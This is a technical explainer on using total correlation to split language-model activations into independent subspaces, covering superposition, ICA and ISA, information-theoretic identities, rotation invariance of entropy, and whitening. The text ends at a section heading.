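# Total correlation as an objective for finding independent subspaces in neural network activations

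## The task: splitting activations into parts that can be read separately

In information theory, total correlation measures how far several random variables are from being jointly independent. It is zero when they are independent and grows with the information they share. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks work internally, use it as an objective to minimize. They rotate the space of a network's activations (its intermediate results), divide the rotated coordinates into blocks, and look for the rotation that makes the blocks as independent as possible. If the blocks are independent, the contents of one give no information about the others, and researchers can hope to study each block separately.

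### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes on vectors, which are lists of numbers. An *activation* is the vector at one layer for one input position. In a language model the positions are tokens (words or pieces of words), so a text of ten tokens gives ten activations per layer. GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has activations of 768 numbers, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

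Most current language models are transformers, and the activations that matter most in a transformer belong to its *residual stream*, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier layers have added. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions, often work in only 64 or 128 dimensions each, so two heads can write to non-overlapping parts of the stream. What a head writes stays there until a later layer removes it.

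The architecture gives no special role to the individual coordinates of this stream. If you rotated the whole stream, and rotated every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from the AI company Anthropic, starts from the finding that the coordinates of trained models do have some significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. That is still no reason to expect each coordinate to have a single meaning, so anyone who wants to read the stream has to choose the axes.

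### Neurons, features and superposition

Other parts of a network have natural axes. Inside a transformer's MLP layers, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, and researchers call those coordinates neurons. Ideally each neuron would respond to one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier with one neuron for the colour red, one for left-facing curves and one for dog snouts. Some neurons in image models come close to this. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

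Interpretability work has therefore moved from neurons to *features*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. On this picture an activation h is approximately a weighted sum,

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

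The number of features, m, may exceed the number of dimensions, d. A network can still store them all along directions that are not all orthogonal, which is called *superposition*. In the toy-model experiments, a small network had to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread out as a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere, because an active feature also produces a weak false signal for its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out small errors.

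How far superposition occurs in large language models is less settled, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis there. Neurons can also be mixed without superposition. If a network stores its features along orthogonal directions that are tilted against the neuron axes, every neuron responds to several features even though the directions don't overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point and adds that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

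A method built on rotation can undo a tilt completely, but it cannot give five features in a plane an axis each. With superposition, the best it can do is put the features that overlap into the same block and keep the rest out.

### Why blocks of several dimensions

Blocks are also useful because much of what a language model must represent is a variable that takes one of many values at a time, such as the previous token, the position in the text, or the subject of the sentence. A single direction represents such a variable poorly because the values lie along a line, and a later layer that applies a linear map and a threshold can pick out the value at either end but not one in the middle. If the values are arranged around a circle in two dimensions, the same operation can pick out any of them. A few more dimensions allow thousands of values to be further apart.

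*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) argues that the values of one variable should be in superposition within one set of dimensions, and that different variables should occupy orthogonal sets of dimensions. Features that never occur together can share dimensions without interfering, and the values of a single variable never occur together. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token. Features that often occur together need directions closer to orthogonal to limit interference.

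Huang and Hahn checked this on a toy network with 40 features and 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. After training, directions from different groups were orthogonal, directions within a group overlapped, and each group took up five dimensions. The separation weakened when each group was silent three quarters of the time, because features from the two groups were then active together less often. Since the groups were built into the data, the experiment shows what a network does with such structure but not how much of it there is in language.

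In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on eleven tasks from cognitive science, using data that were not designed around exclusive features. They then looked for parts of the network whose removal would damage one of two unrelated tasks and spare the other. In one type of network, the best-known way of assigning neurons to tasks scored 0.00 on their measure of selective damage, and a more thorough search over neurons scored 0.08. Blocks of coordinates after a rotation scored 0.37, and blocks after a transformation that could also stretch and skew the space scored 0.47. The network therefore had separable parts that neither neuron-based method had found, and requiring right angles lowered the score.

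### The terms of the problem

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty of a random variable. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, while flipping a coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of zero. Continuous quantities such as activations have a differential entropy instead, which depends on how widely the values spread and can be negative. A number drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1 has a differential entropy of 0 bits, and one drawn from an interval of length ½ has −1 bit. *Joint entropy* is the entropy of several variables taken together. Two independent fair coin flips have a joint entropy of two bits, but one flip and a photograph of its result have a joint entropy of only one bit, because the photograph adds no uncertainty.

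Two variables are *independent* when learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y is x², their correlation is zero, yet x determines y. *Mutual information* detects this kind of dependence. It is the sum of two variables' entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. For the two separate coins it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, and for the coin and its photograph it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Total correlation applies the same subtraction to any number of variables.

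A *subspace* is a set of directions in activation space, as the floor of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of the room. An *orthogonal matrix* rotates or reflects space, so it preserves lengths, angles and volumes. For example, an eighth of a turn clockwise in the plane takes the point (1, 1) to (√2, 0), which is the same distance from the origin. A *partition* is an orthogonal matrix together with a list of block sizes that add up to the full dimension. In three dimensions, the list [2, 1] puts the first two coordinates after rotation in one block and the third in another.

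The task is to find an orthogonal matrix R and block sizes d₁, …, d_S, with d₁ + … + d_S = d, such that the blocks of the rotated vector Rh are as independent as possible. The method uses only a sample of activations, without labels or the network's weights.

Huang and Hahn give a small example in which three mutually exclusive features point in different directions within the horizontal plane (x and y), and two more lie along the vertical axis (z). Every activation is the sum of at most one horizontal and one vertical feature, and the two choices are independent. Splitting the space into (x, y) and z therefore gives independent blocks, but splitting it into (x, z) and y does not, because each horizontal feature sets x and y together, so y carries information about x. If all the data is then rotated by an unknown amount, the task is to find a rotation that separates the two independent blocks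 again.

Independence alone does not determine the block sizes. If a single block contains all d dimensions, the total correlation is zero because there is no other block to depend on, but nothing has been separated. Any usable method must therefore also favor small blocks.

### Where the idea comes from

Satosi Watanabe introduced total correlation in a 1960 paper on the analysis of multivariate correlation. The idea of searching for a transformation that makes the outputs independent came from signal processing.

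*Independent component analysis* (ICA) finds a linear transformation whose individual output coordinates are as independent as possible. In the usual example, several microphones at a cocktail party each record a different mixture of the same voices, and ICA recovers the voices from the recordings alone, assuming that the speakers talk independently. Pierre Comon gave the method its general formulation in 1994. Classical ICA assumes as many sources as there are dimensions, which superposition rules out in a network. Barez and colleagues report that early attempts on activations showed no gain in interpretability over newer methods. They also cite Liu and Han (2026), who got ICA to perform comparably to those methods and attributed the earlier failures to implementations poorly suited to activations. *ICA Lens* (2026) also revisits ICA for language models, with a more stable fitting procedure.

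*Independent subspace analysis* (ISA) does the same with blocks of coordinates, and allows dependence within a block. ICA is the special case in which every block has size one. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* adapts the party example to several groups holding separate conversations, where people respond only to others in their own group. *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiography* (2021) gives the medical example of separating a mother's heart signals from those of her fetus. Each heart produces several related signals, and the two sets are independent. Jean-François Cardoso proposed components of several dimensions in 1998, and Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer applied independent subspaces to natural images in 2000.

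Huang and Hahn brought the search for independent blocks to language models in 2025, in work presented at ICLR 2026. Their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), learns the rotation by shrinking the distances between nearest neighbours inside each block, which they interpret as a rough way to lower total correlation. In GPT-2 Small, they found separate blocks for the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic.

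### How the task differs from other searches

The most common tool for decomposing activations is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, usually several times longer than d. Each direction tends to represent a single value, such as "the previous token is *the*", so one variable may be spread over thousands of directions. The directions used also change with every input. A partition stays the same for all inputs, and a rotation loses no information, whereas the sparse sum is only approximate. However, the autoencoder's directions are easier to label, because a person can read the inputs that activate each one, while a block of 64 dimensions has no single on/off state.

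Supervised searches also look for subspaces, but someone has to name the variable first. Distributed alignment search, by Geiger and colleagues, learns a rotation that lines up a block with a variable in a causal model that the researcher has written down. Saha and colleagues needed paraphrases of each sentence, as well as sentences with the same grammatical template and different words, to separate meaning from grammar in language models. Supervised search is more direct when the variable is known and the data exist, but it will not find a variable that nobody thought of.

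Some other methods also find subspaces without concept labels. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai et al., 2022) also splits activations into blocks with an orthogonal matrix, but chooses the blocks for their relevance to a particular prediction. For an image classifier's output "basketball", it found four blocks, which covered the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions and fits a separate subspace in each, so no single set of axes applies to the whole space.

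Minimising total correlation over a single partition involves these steps, in order:

1. Define one number for the dependence among all the blocks at once.
2. Use the properties of rotation to reduce that number to a sum of the blocks' own entropies.
3. Work out when the minimum picks out a single, meaningful partition.
4. Estimate the entropies from a finite sample of activations.
5. Search for the best rotation.
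6. Choose the number and sizes of the blocks.
7. Test the blocks in the running network, by changing one at a time and measuring what happens to the output.

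## Measuring dependence among several subspaces at once

A search over rotations needs a single number that scores all the blocks together. The rotated activation consists of blocks X₁, …, X_S, where X_s is a vector of d_s numbers. Total correlation compares the joint distribution of these blocks with the one they would have if each block kept its own distribution but were independent of the others.

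### Two definitions that agree

The first definition uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution p is from another distribution q. It is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over values x drawn from p:

D(p‖q) = E_p[log(p(x)/q(x))].

For total correlation, p is the joint distribution of the blocks, and q is the product of their marginals (a marginal is the distribution of one block taken alone):

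TC(X₁; …; X_S) = D( p(x₁, …, x_S) ‖ p(x₁) × … × p(x_S) ).

In the earlier example of the coin flip and its photograph, the joint distribution gives probability ½ to two heads and ½ to two tails, while the product of the marginals gives ¼ to each of the four combinations. The ratio of joint to product is 2 for both outcomes that can occur, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the total correlation is 1 bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

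The second definition is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

TC(X₁; …; X_S) = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S).

The two agree because the logarithm of the ratio splits into log p(x₁, …, x_S) − log p(x₁) − … − log p(x_S). Entropy is the average of −log p, so averaging these terms gives the sum of the blocks' entropies minus their joint entropy. With two blocks, this is mutual information.

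The first form makes it easy to show that total correlation is never negative. For any positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1 (in natural logarithms), with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(x)/p(x) gives

−D(p‖q) = E_p[log(q/p)] ≤ E_p[q/p] − 1 ≤ 0,

where the last step holds because E_p[q/p] adds up the probability that q gives to outcomes possible under p, which is at most 1. The divergence is therefore zero only if p and q are the same distribution. For total correlation, that means the joint distribution equals the product of the marginals, which is the definition of joint independence.

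There are many distributions with independent blocks, and the product of the marginals may look like an arbitrary one to compare with. Cardoso (2022), in *Independent component analysis in the light of Information Geometry*, shows that it is the closest. If q is any distribution with independent parts q₁, …, q_S, then

D(p‖q) = TC + D(p₁‖q₁) + … + D(p_S‖q_S),

where p_s is the marginal of part s. The extra terms vanish only when q uses the true marginals, so total correlation is the distance to the nearest independent distribution. Cardoso also gives a statistical reason for minimizing it. Suppose someone assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, with unknown source distributions, and looks for the mixture that makes the data most probable. That search amounts to minimizing total correlation.

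Cardoso calls the quantity "mutual information", as do many papers on ICA. *Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011) lists "multi-information" and "integration" among its other names. Huang and Hahn use the second definition, with subspaces as the variables. Neither definition involves features or superposition, so Huang and Hahn argue that low total correlation justifies a partition even if the model's features don't fall into strictly exclusive groups.

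Activations are continuous, so the entropies here are differential entropies, whose values change with the units of measurement. Kraskov, Stögbauer and colleagues explain in *Hierarchical Clustering Using Mutual Information* why the difference of entropies avoids this problem. If you cut an m-dimensional space into small cells with sides of length Δ, the ordinary entropy of the cell numbers is approximately the differential entropy minus m log Δ. The block dimensions add up to d, so the log Δ terms of the blocks cancel against that of the joint entropy. The difference therefore measures shared information in the usual sense, and it can be infinite, for example when two blocks hold exact copies of the same continuous number.

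### The chain rule

You can also build up total correlation one block at a time. The joint entropy is the entropy of the first block, plus what remains uncertain about the second once you know the first, and so on:

H(X₁, …, X_S) = H(X₁) + H(X₂ | X₁) + … + H(X_S | X₁, …, X_{S−1}).

The vertical bar means "given". Substituting this into the second definition pairs each H(X_s) with the corresponding conditional entropy, and the difference between the two is a mutual information. The first pair cancels, which leaves

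TC(X₁; …; X_S) = I(X₂; X₁) + I(X₃; X₁, X₂) + … + I(X_S; X₁, …, X_{S−1}).

Each term is the information that a new block shares with all the earlier blocks taken together. The terms depend on the order of the blocks, but their sum doesn't. No term is negative, so adding a block never lowers the total.

The rule also bounds how much information a single block shares with the others. Any block can be put last, and its term is then the information it shares with all the others combined, which cannot exceed the total correlation. If the total correlation of a partition is 0.1 bits, no block shares more than 0.1 bits with the rest of the activation. *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (Austin, 2018) proves this and also shows that the total correlation is at most S − 1 times the largest amount of information any block shares with the rest.

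Austin also proves that processing each variable separately cannot increase total correlation. For example, if a researcher trains one classifier to read the topic from one block and another to read the position from a second block, the two outputs can share no more information than the blocks do. This matters for interpretability because people usually study what they can read out of a block rather than its raw coordinates. If the processing is reversible, such as a rotation within one block, the total correlation stays the same.

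### Why adding up pairs does not work

The sum of the mutual information between every pair of blocks can underestimate or overestimate the dependence among all the blocks, although it would be simpler to compute.

The pairwise sum can be lower than the total correlation. One example is two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or, a third bit that is 1 when exactly one of the first two is 1. Any two of these bits are independent, so the pairwise sum is 0 bits. But any two also determine the third, so the joint entropy is 2 bits. The separate entropies add up to 3 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit. In the chain rule, the first term, I(X₁; X₂), is 0 bits and the second, I(X₃; X₁, X₂), is 1 bit.

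Suppose a model adds two random numbers, and three subspaces hold the last digit of each number and the last digit of their sum. Any two of these digits are independent, but together they determine the third. The pairwise mutual informations therefore sum to zero, while the total correlation is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

The pairwise sum can be too high, as it is for three standard Gaussian variables (mean 0, variance 1) in which every pair has correlation 0.5. Two Gaussians with correlation ρ have mutual information −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.144 nats here, so the three pairs sum to 0.43 nats. The total correlation is only 0.35 nats. By the chain rule, it is the sum of the 0.144 nats the second variable shares with the first and the 0.203 nats the third shares with the first two together. The pairwise sum counts 0.288 nats for the third variable because it double-counts the information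 that the first two both provide about the third.

These errors can also reverse a ranking. The Gaussians have a pairwise sum of 0.62 bits and a total correlation of 0.5 bits, while the exclusive-or has a pairwise sum of 0 bits and a total correlation of 1 bit. Minimizing the pairwise sum would select the exclusive-or, even though its total correlation is twice as high.

How often this happens in trained networks is an open question. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) studied randomly drawn probability distributions and compared two kinds of dependence: redundancy, where several variables carry the same information, and synergy, which appears only when you consider three or more variables together. Synergy increasingly outweighed redundancy as the number of variables grew. With eight Gaussian variables, they needed more than a thousand random draws to find one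 exception. But they warn that real systems may be less dominated by synergy than random ones. Recordings from the retina give some evidence from a real system. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) reports that a model based on firing rates and pairwise correlations was sufficient for groups of about ten neurons, but such models failed for larger populations.

If the data are a linear mixture of independent single-coordinate sources, as ICA assumes, making every pair of outputs independent recovers the sources. Póczos, Szabó and colleagues point out in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* that when the sources are blocks of coordinates, pairwise dependence isn't always enough to recover the hidden subspaces. They add that pairwise methods still seem to work well in many practical problems.

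### The formula for Gaussian blocks

Total correlation has a closed form if the whole activation vector is Gaussian. A Gaussian vector with k coordinates and covariance matrix Σ has entropy ½ ln((2πe)ᵏ det Σ), where the determinant det Σ measures how much volume the distribution fills. Write Σ_s for the covariance matrix of block s alone and Σ for that of the full vector. The factors of 2πe cancel because the block sizes add up to d, and

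TC = ½ (ln det Σ₁ + … + ln det Σ_S − ln det Σ).

*Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) derives an equivalent expression from the other definition. The expression is the divergence between a Gaussian with the full covariance and one with all covariances between different blocks set to zero.

If every block is a single coordinate with variance 1, the formula reduces to −½ ln det R, where R is the correlation matrix. For the three Gaussians above, det R is 0.5, which gives ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats. *On the Log Determinant of Sample Correlation Matrices under Gaussianity* (2026) traces the use of det R to a 1932 paper by Samuel Wilks. The logarithm of det R is proportional to the logarithm of the classical likelihood ratio for testing whether Gaussian variables are all independent.

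The formula uses only covariances, so it can be badly wrong for non-Gaussian distributions. The three exclusive-or bits are uncorrelated, so the formula gives 0, but the true value is 1 bit. For two copies of one fair bit, the formula gives infinity because the covariance determinant is zero, even though the true value is again 1 bit. Cardoso's analysis shows that, for continuous data, the total correlation is the Gaussian value, plus the non-Gaussianity of the whole vector, minus the non-Gaussianities of the parts. The non-Gaussianity of a variable is its divergence from a Gaussian with the same covariance. The non-Gaussianity terms can add up to a positive or negative correction, so the Gaussian value is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the total correlation.

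### Dependence between blocks and inside them

Total correlation can apply to the blocks or to the individual coordinates x₁, …, x_d, and a simple identity connects the two. Over all the coordinates, it is

TC(x₁; …; x_d) = H(x₁) + … + H(x_d) − H(x₁, …, x_d).

Inside block s, it is the sum of the entropies of that block's coordinates minus the entropy of the block, H(X_s). Subtract this from the first expression for every block. All the single-coordinate entropies cancel, and what remains is H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(x₁, …, x_d), the total correlation between the blocks. Therefore

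TC between blocks = TC among all coordinates − sum of the TCs inside the blocks.

For example, suppose four coordinates hold a, a, b and b, where a and b are independent fair bits. The total correlation among the coordinates is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. If the blocks are (a, a) and (b, b), each contains 1 bit of internal dependence, and the blocks are independent of each other. If they are (a, b) and (a, b), all 2 bits are between the blocks. For the three Gaussians, with the first two in one block, 0.144 of the 0.347 nats are inside that block and 0.203 are between it and the third variable.

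So for fixed coordinates, a good grouping has little dependence between blocks and much within them. Póczos and colleagues call the first term on the right the ICA objective and the second a kind of "anti-ICA" term, because it rewards dependence inside the blocks. This suggests a shortcut of running ICA first and then sorting its outputs into groups.

Kraskov and colleagues used the identity in this way on an electrocardiogram of a pregnant woman. They ran ICA on 24 channels made from the original recordings and delayed copies, but the outputs were not fully independent. They then repeatedly joined the two most dependent groups of outputs, measuring dependence relative to group size. The mother's heartbeat dominated a group of five outputs with about 1.44 nats of internal dependence, and the fetal heartbeat dominated a group of three with about 0.3 nats.

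When the rotation can also change, high dependence inside the blocks no longer shows by itself that the blocks are independent of each other. Suppose a block contains two independent numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1. Rotating the block by 45 degrees makes its two coordinates dependent, because a large value of one now limits the range of the other. The total correlation inside the block rises, but the total correlation over all coordinates rises by the same amount, and the block's dependence on the other blocks doesn't change. The quantity to minimize is therefore the total correlation over all coordinates minus the sum of the total correlations inside the blocks.

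### Other measures for more than two variables

Mutual information has several other extensions to three or more variables. *Dual total correlation* is the joint entropy minus what remains uncertain about each variable once you know all the others:

DTC = H(X₁, …, X_S) − Σ_s H(X_s | all the other blocks).

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, interpret dual total correlation as the randomness that variables share, and total correlation as the strength of the constraints that bind them. For three variables, *interaction information* is I(X₁; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂ | X₃), which is how much the information between two variables drops when you know the third. Some papers, including Timme and colleagues', use the opposite sign.

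The table lists the values in bits for four small examples. In the last example, the third variable is a label with four values, one for each combination of the two bits.

| Three variables | Sum over pairs | Total correlation | Dual total correlation | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent fair bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two fair bits and their exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
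| Three copies of one fair bit | 3 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Two fair bits and a label for their combination | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Interaction information is unsuitable as an objective. A search that minimized it would prefer the exclusive-or, at −1, to independence, at 0. Minimizing its absolute value wouldn't help, because the labelled bits are strongly dependent and also score 0. Interaction information is even harder to interpret with more variables. Timme and colleagues added a fourth, irrelevant bit to the exclusive-or, and the interaction information of all four became zero, while the total correlation would still be 1 bit. Rosas and colleagues proposed the O-information, which is total correlation minus dual total correlation, as a better extension to large groups. It helps distinguish redundancy from synergy, but *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics* (2026) notes that it can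 also be zero for dependent variables, so it has the same defect as an objective.

Dual total correlation is a more serious alternative because it is never negative and is zero only under joint independence. The two measures differ when some dependence remains, as it probably will in real activations. Suppose a model reads text in two languages, and its blocks are independent within each language, but every block also reveals which language the text is in. Austin shows that a mixture of k distributions, each with independent blocks, has a dual total correlation of at most log k, which is 1 bit here regardless of the number of blocks. Total correlation increases by as much as 1 bit with each further block that reveals the language, and would be 11 bits with 12 blocks. A search could therefore reduce total correlation much more than dual total correlation by confining information about the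 language to one block.

Dual total correlation is also harder to compute. It depends on the uncertainty left in each block given the others, which is the joint entropy minus the entropy of all the other blocks together. For a 64-dimensional block in GPT-2 Small, this requires estimating an entropy in 704 dimensions. Total correlation needs only the entropy of each block and the joint entropy, and the joint entropy is the same for every rotation.

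## Why rotation leaves joint entropy unchanged, and what that buys

Joint entropy is the hardest term of total correlation to estimate, because for GPT-2 Small it describes a distribution in 768 dimensions. A search over rotations can ignore this term, because rotations preserve volume and therefore leave joint entropy unchanged. The proof assumes that the activations have a density, a function p(x) that gives the probability per unit volume around each point x.

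### How a matrix changes entropy

Let X be a random vector with density p, and let A be an invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo. Multiplying by A moves a small region around x to a region around Ax, and multiplies its volume by |det A|, the absolute value of the determinant. The new region holds the same probability as the old one, so the density falls by the same factor:

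p_AX(Ax) = p(x) / |det A|.

Differential entropy, written h from here on, is the average of −ln p. Taking −ln of both sides and averaging gives

h(AX) = h(X) + ln|det A|.

For example, doubling all 768 coordinates of an activation multiplies volumes by 2⁷⁶⁸. That adds 768 bits of differential entropy, although the activation holds no more information than before.

An orthogonal matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, and R and Rᵀ have the same determinant, so (det R)² = 1. Therefore |det R| = 1, so log |det R| = 0 and h(RX) = h(X).

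### From total correlation to a sum of entropies

Write Y₁, …, Y_S for the blocks of the rotated vector RX. Their total correlation is

TC(Y₁; …; Y_S) = h(Y₁) + … + h(Y_S) − h(X).

The joint entropy does not depend on the rotation R, so the rotation that minimizes the sum of the block entropies also minimizes total correlation. If one rotation has a sum 5 nats lower than another, its total correlation is also 5 nats lower.

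This step is standard in ICA. Learned-Miller and Fisher (2003), in *ICA Using Spacings Estimates of Entropy*, start from Comon's 1994 objective, the total correlation of the individual output coordinates. For a general matrix W, it equals the sum of the coordinate entropies, minus h(X), minus ln|det W|. They restrict W to rotations, so the last two terms are constant and they can minimize the sum of coordinate entropies directly. Huang and Hahn apply the same argument to blocks. They call it a heuristic interpretation, because neighbour distances reflect entropy only loosely.

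Not having to estimate the joint entropy helps a lot, but it does not make the problem easy. One of Huang and Hahn's partitions of GPT-2 Small has 13 blocks, the largest with 128 dimensions, so the search never has to estimate an entropy in more than 128 dimensions. But Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the number of samples needed for a good entropy estimate can grow exponentially with dimension, even after noise has smoothed the distribution.

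You also cannot tell from the sum of the block entropies alone how dependent the blocks still are. If the sum is −40 nats, the blocks are independent when h(X) is also −40 nats, but they have 20 nats of dependence when h(X) is −60 nats. A search can rank rotations without knowing h(X), but judging how independent the blocks are under the best rotation requires a separate measurement. Huang and Hahn estimate the mutual information between pairs of blocks for this purpose.

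### A square and a Gaussian

Two independent numbers, each uniform on an interval of length 1, are jointly uniform on a square of area 1, so their joint entropy is ln 1 = 0. Now suppose we rotate the square by an angle t between 0 and 45 degrees.

The first new coordinate is the sum of two independent uniform numbers, one spread over a length of cos t and the other over sin t. Its density is a trapezoid with a flat top of height 1/cos t and width cos t − sin t, and a slope of width sin t on each side. The flat part contributes (1 − tan t) ln(cos t) to the entropy, and the two slopes together contribute tan t ln(cos t) + ½ tan t. These add up to

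ln(cos t) + ½ tan t.

The second coordinate has the same distribution. Since the joint entropy is zero, the total correlation is

TC = 2 ln(cos t) + tan t.

The Gaussian example has two independent coordinates with variances 4 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees makes both variances 2.5 but leaves the determinant of the covariance matrix at 4. By the formula for Gaussian blocks, the total correlation is then ½ ln(2.5 × 2.5 / 4) = 0.223 nats, and at a general angle t it is ½ ln(1 + (9/16) sin² 2t).

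| Angle | Total correlation of the square (nats) | Total correlation of the Gaussian (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.146 | 0.032 |
| 30° | 0.290 | 0.176 |
| 45° | 0.307 | 0.223 |

In both cases the total correlation is lowest when the axes line up with the independent coordinates. The square's curve has a sharp corner at 0 degrees, so even a small error in the angle shows clearly, while the Gaussian's curve is flat there.

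Learned-Miller and Fisher simulated the uniform case with 250 samples and 150 angles between 0 and 90 degrees. Averaged over 100 trials, their estimate of the sum had a clear minimum at 0 degrees and a maximum at 45. Individual trials also had several false minima.

The two examples differ in which property identifies the right angle. The square's coordinates have equal variance and zero correlation at every angle, so only a measure that goes beyond variances and correlations can find its axes. For the Gaussian, only the unequal variances identify the angle. *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) adds a rectangle, whose axes either kind of measure can find, and a circle, representing a Gaussian with equal variances, which has no preferred axes.

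### Matrices that stretch and skew

Rotations are a small part of what a linear map can do. For a general invertible matrix A, the total correlation of the blocks of AX is

TC = h(Y₁) + … + h(Y_S) − h(X) − ln|det A|,

and the last term has to stay. Without it, a search could lower the sum forever by shrinking the data. Dividing everything by 1,000 lowers the entropy of every coordinate by about 6.9 nats and leaves the dependence between blocks as it was.

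The extra term cancels if A acts on each block separately, multiplying block s by an invertible matrix B_s. The entropy of each block then changes by ln|det B_s|, and these changes sum to ln|det A|, so total correlation stays the same. Any other reversible processing inside a block also leaves it unchanged. The scale and axes inside a block can therefore be chosen for convenience. Huang and Hahn rescale each block to a standard variance before measuring mutual information, which reduces estimation error without changing the true mutual information.

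Stretching one block while keeping the others fixed raises the sum of the block entropies but leaves the total correlation unchanged. The sum can therefore replace total correlation as the objective only when comparing rotations of the same data.

### Why ICA and ISA whiten first

*Whitening* is a linear rescaling that gives the data unit variance in every direction and so removes all correlations. It reduces the search over all invertible matrices to a search over rotations.

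Suppose X = MS, where S has independent blocks and M is an unknown invertible matrix. Since scale and axes inside a block are free, you can choose them so that the covariance matrix of S is the identity. The covariance matrix of X is then MMᵀ. Whitening multiplies X by a matrix V that makes the covariance of VX the identity too, so

(VM)(VM)ᵀ = I.

VM is therefore orthogonal, and a rotation or reflection of the whitened data recovers the blocks. Póczos and colleagues set up ISA this way.

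Kanavati and colleagues describe the same thing geometrically. Any linear map is a rotation, then a scaling along the axes, then a second rotation. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives the first rotation, and the standard deviations give the scaling. These two steps make up whitening, and only the second rotation requires a measure of independence. In 768 dimensions, an invertible matrix has 589,824 free parameters and a rotation has 294,528, so whitening determines about half of the matrix's parameters from the covariance matrix alone.

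Without this step, a rotation cannot fully separate independent parts that lie along non-orthogonal directions. Consider two sources in a plane. For each coordinate to contain only one source, its axis must be orthogonal to the other source's direction. A rotation keeps the axes orthogonal to each other, so both axes can meet this condition only if the source directions are also orthogonal.

For example, two independent uniform sources of equal strength, stored along directions 60 degrees apart, fill a rhombus. The best rotation lines up one axis with a side of the rhombus but still leaves 0.25 nats of total correlation. Whitening turns the rhombus into a square, and a further rotation brings the total correlation to zero.

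### Whether to whiten activations

Huang and Hahn's algorithm rotates the activations directly, which fits their hypothesis that different variables occupy orthogonal subspaces. They list the assumption of strong orthogonality as one possible reason some small blocks in GPT-2 Small have no clear interpretation. Requiring right angles lowered the score in the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied, which also suggests that the assumption can be too strict.

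*ICA Lens* instead whitens the activations of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B before searching for a rotation. Whitening alone was not enough for a stable fit, because a few tokens have activations of enormous length. With a million activations from GPT-2 Small, the fit met a strict convergence test in 2 of 12 layers, compared with 8 when every activation was first scaled to length 1.

*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) also provides indirect evidence for whitening. It reports more interpretable features after whitening in middle layers of the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The evidence is indirect because the paper used whitening to prepare data for sparse autoencoders, not to search for independent blocks.

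Whitening has two drawbacks. The axes it produces are usually not orthogonal in the original space, so the direction for reading a component differs from the direction for changing it, and *ICA Lens* keeps a separate matrix for each. With an orthogonal matrix the two directions are the same, so it is simpler to replace one block without changing the rest. Whitening also discards differences in variance. The Gaussian with variances 4 and 1 becomes round, and its total correlation is zero at every angle.

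Whitening also doesn't guarantee that independent blocks exist. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) notes this problem for ICA on neural representations, where there may be no orthogonal transformation that makes the components truly independent. Even then, a search will return the rotation with the lowest score.

### What happens without a density

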